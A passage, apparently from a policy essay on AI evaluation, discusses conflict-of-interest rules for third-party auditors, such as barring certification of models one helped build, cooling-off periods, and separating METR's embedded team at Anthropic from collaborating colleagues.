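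Most of these objections apply more to a ban on sharing findings or on ever working for developers than to a narrower rule that nobody may certify a model they helped to build or repair. Under the narrower rule, Goodfire could work on one model while Apollo judged it, and the two could swap roles for a later, unrelated model. Swapping is harder when each model is developed from the previous one, because advice on the earlier model may still affect the later one. A cooling-off period would help only if it lasted longer than that influence. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include them.

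An organisation can also separate the staff who assess a company from those who collaborate with it. METR's embedded team at Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This stops confidential findings from reaching people who may be helping Anthropic, and it lets one organisation do both jobs in a field with few experts. But both groups still work for METR, and its managers could want to protect the collaboration when they decide how bluntly to report the embedded team's findings.
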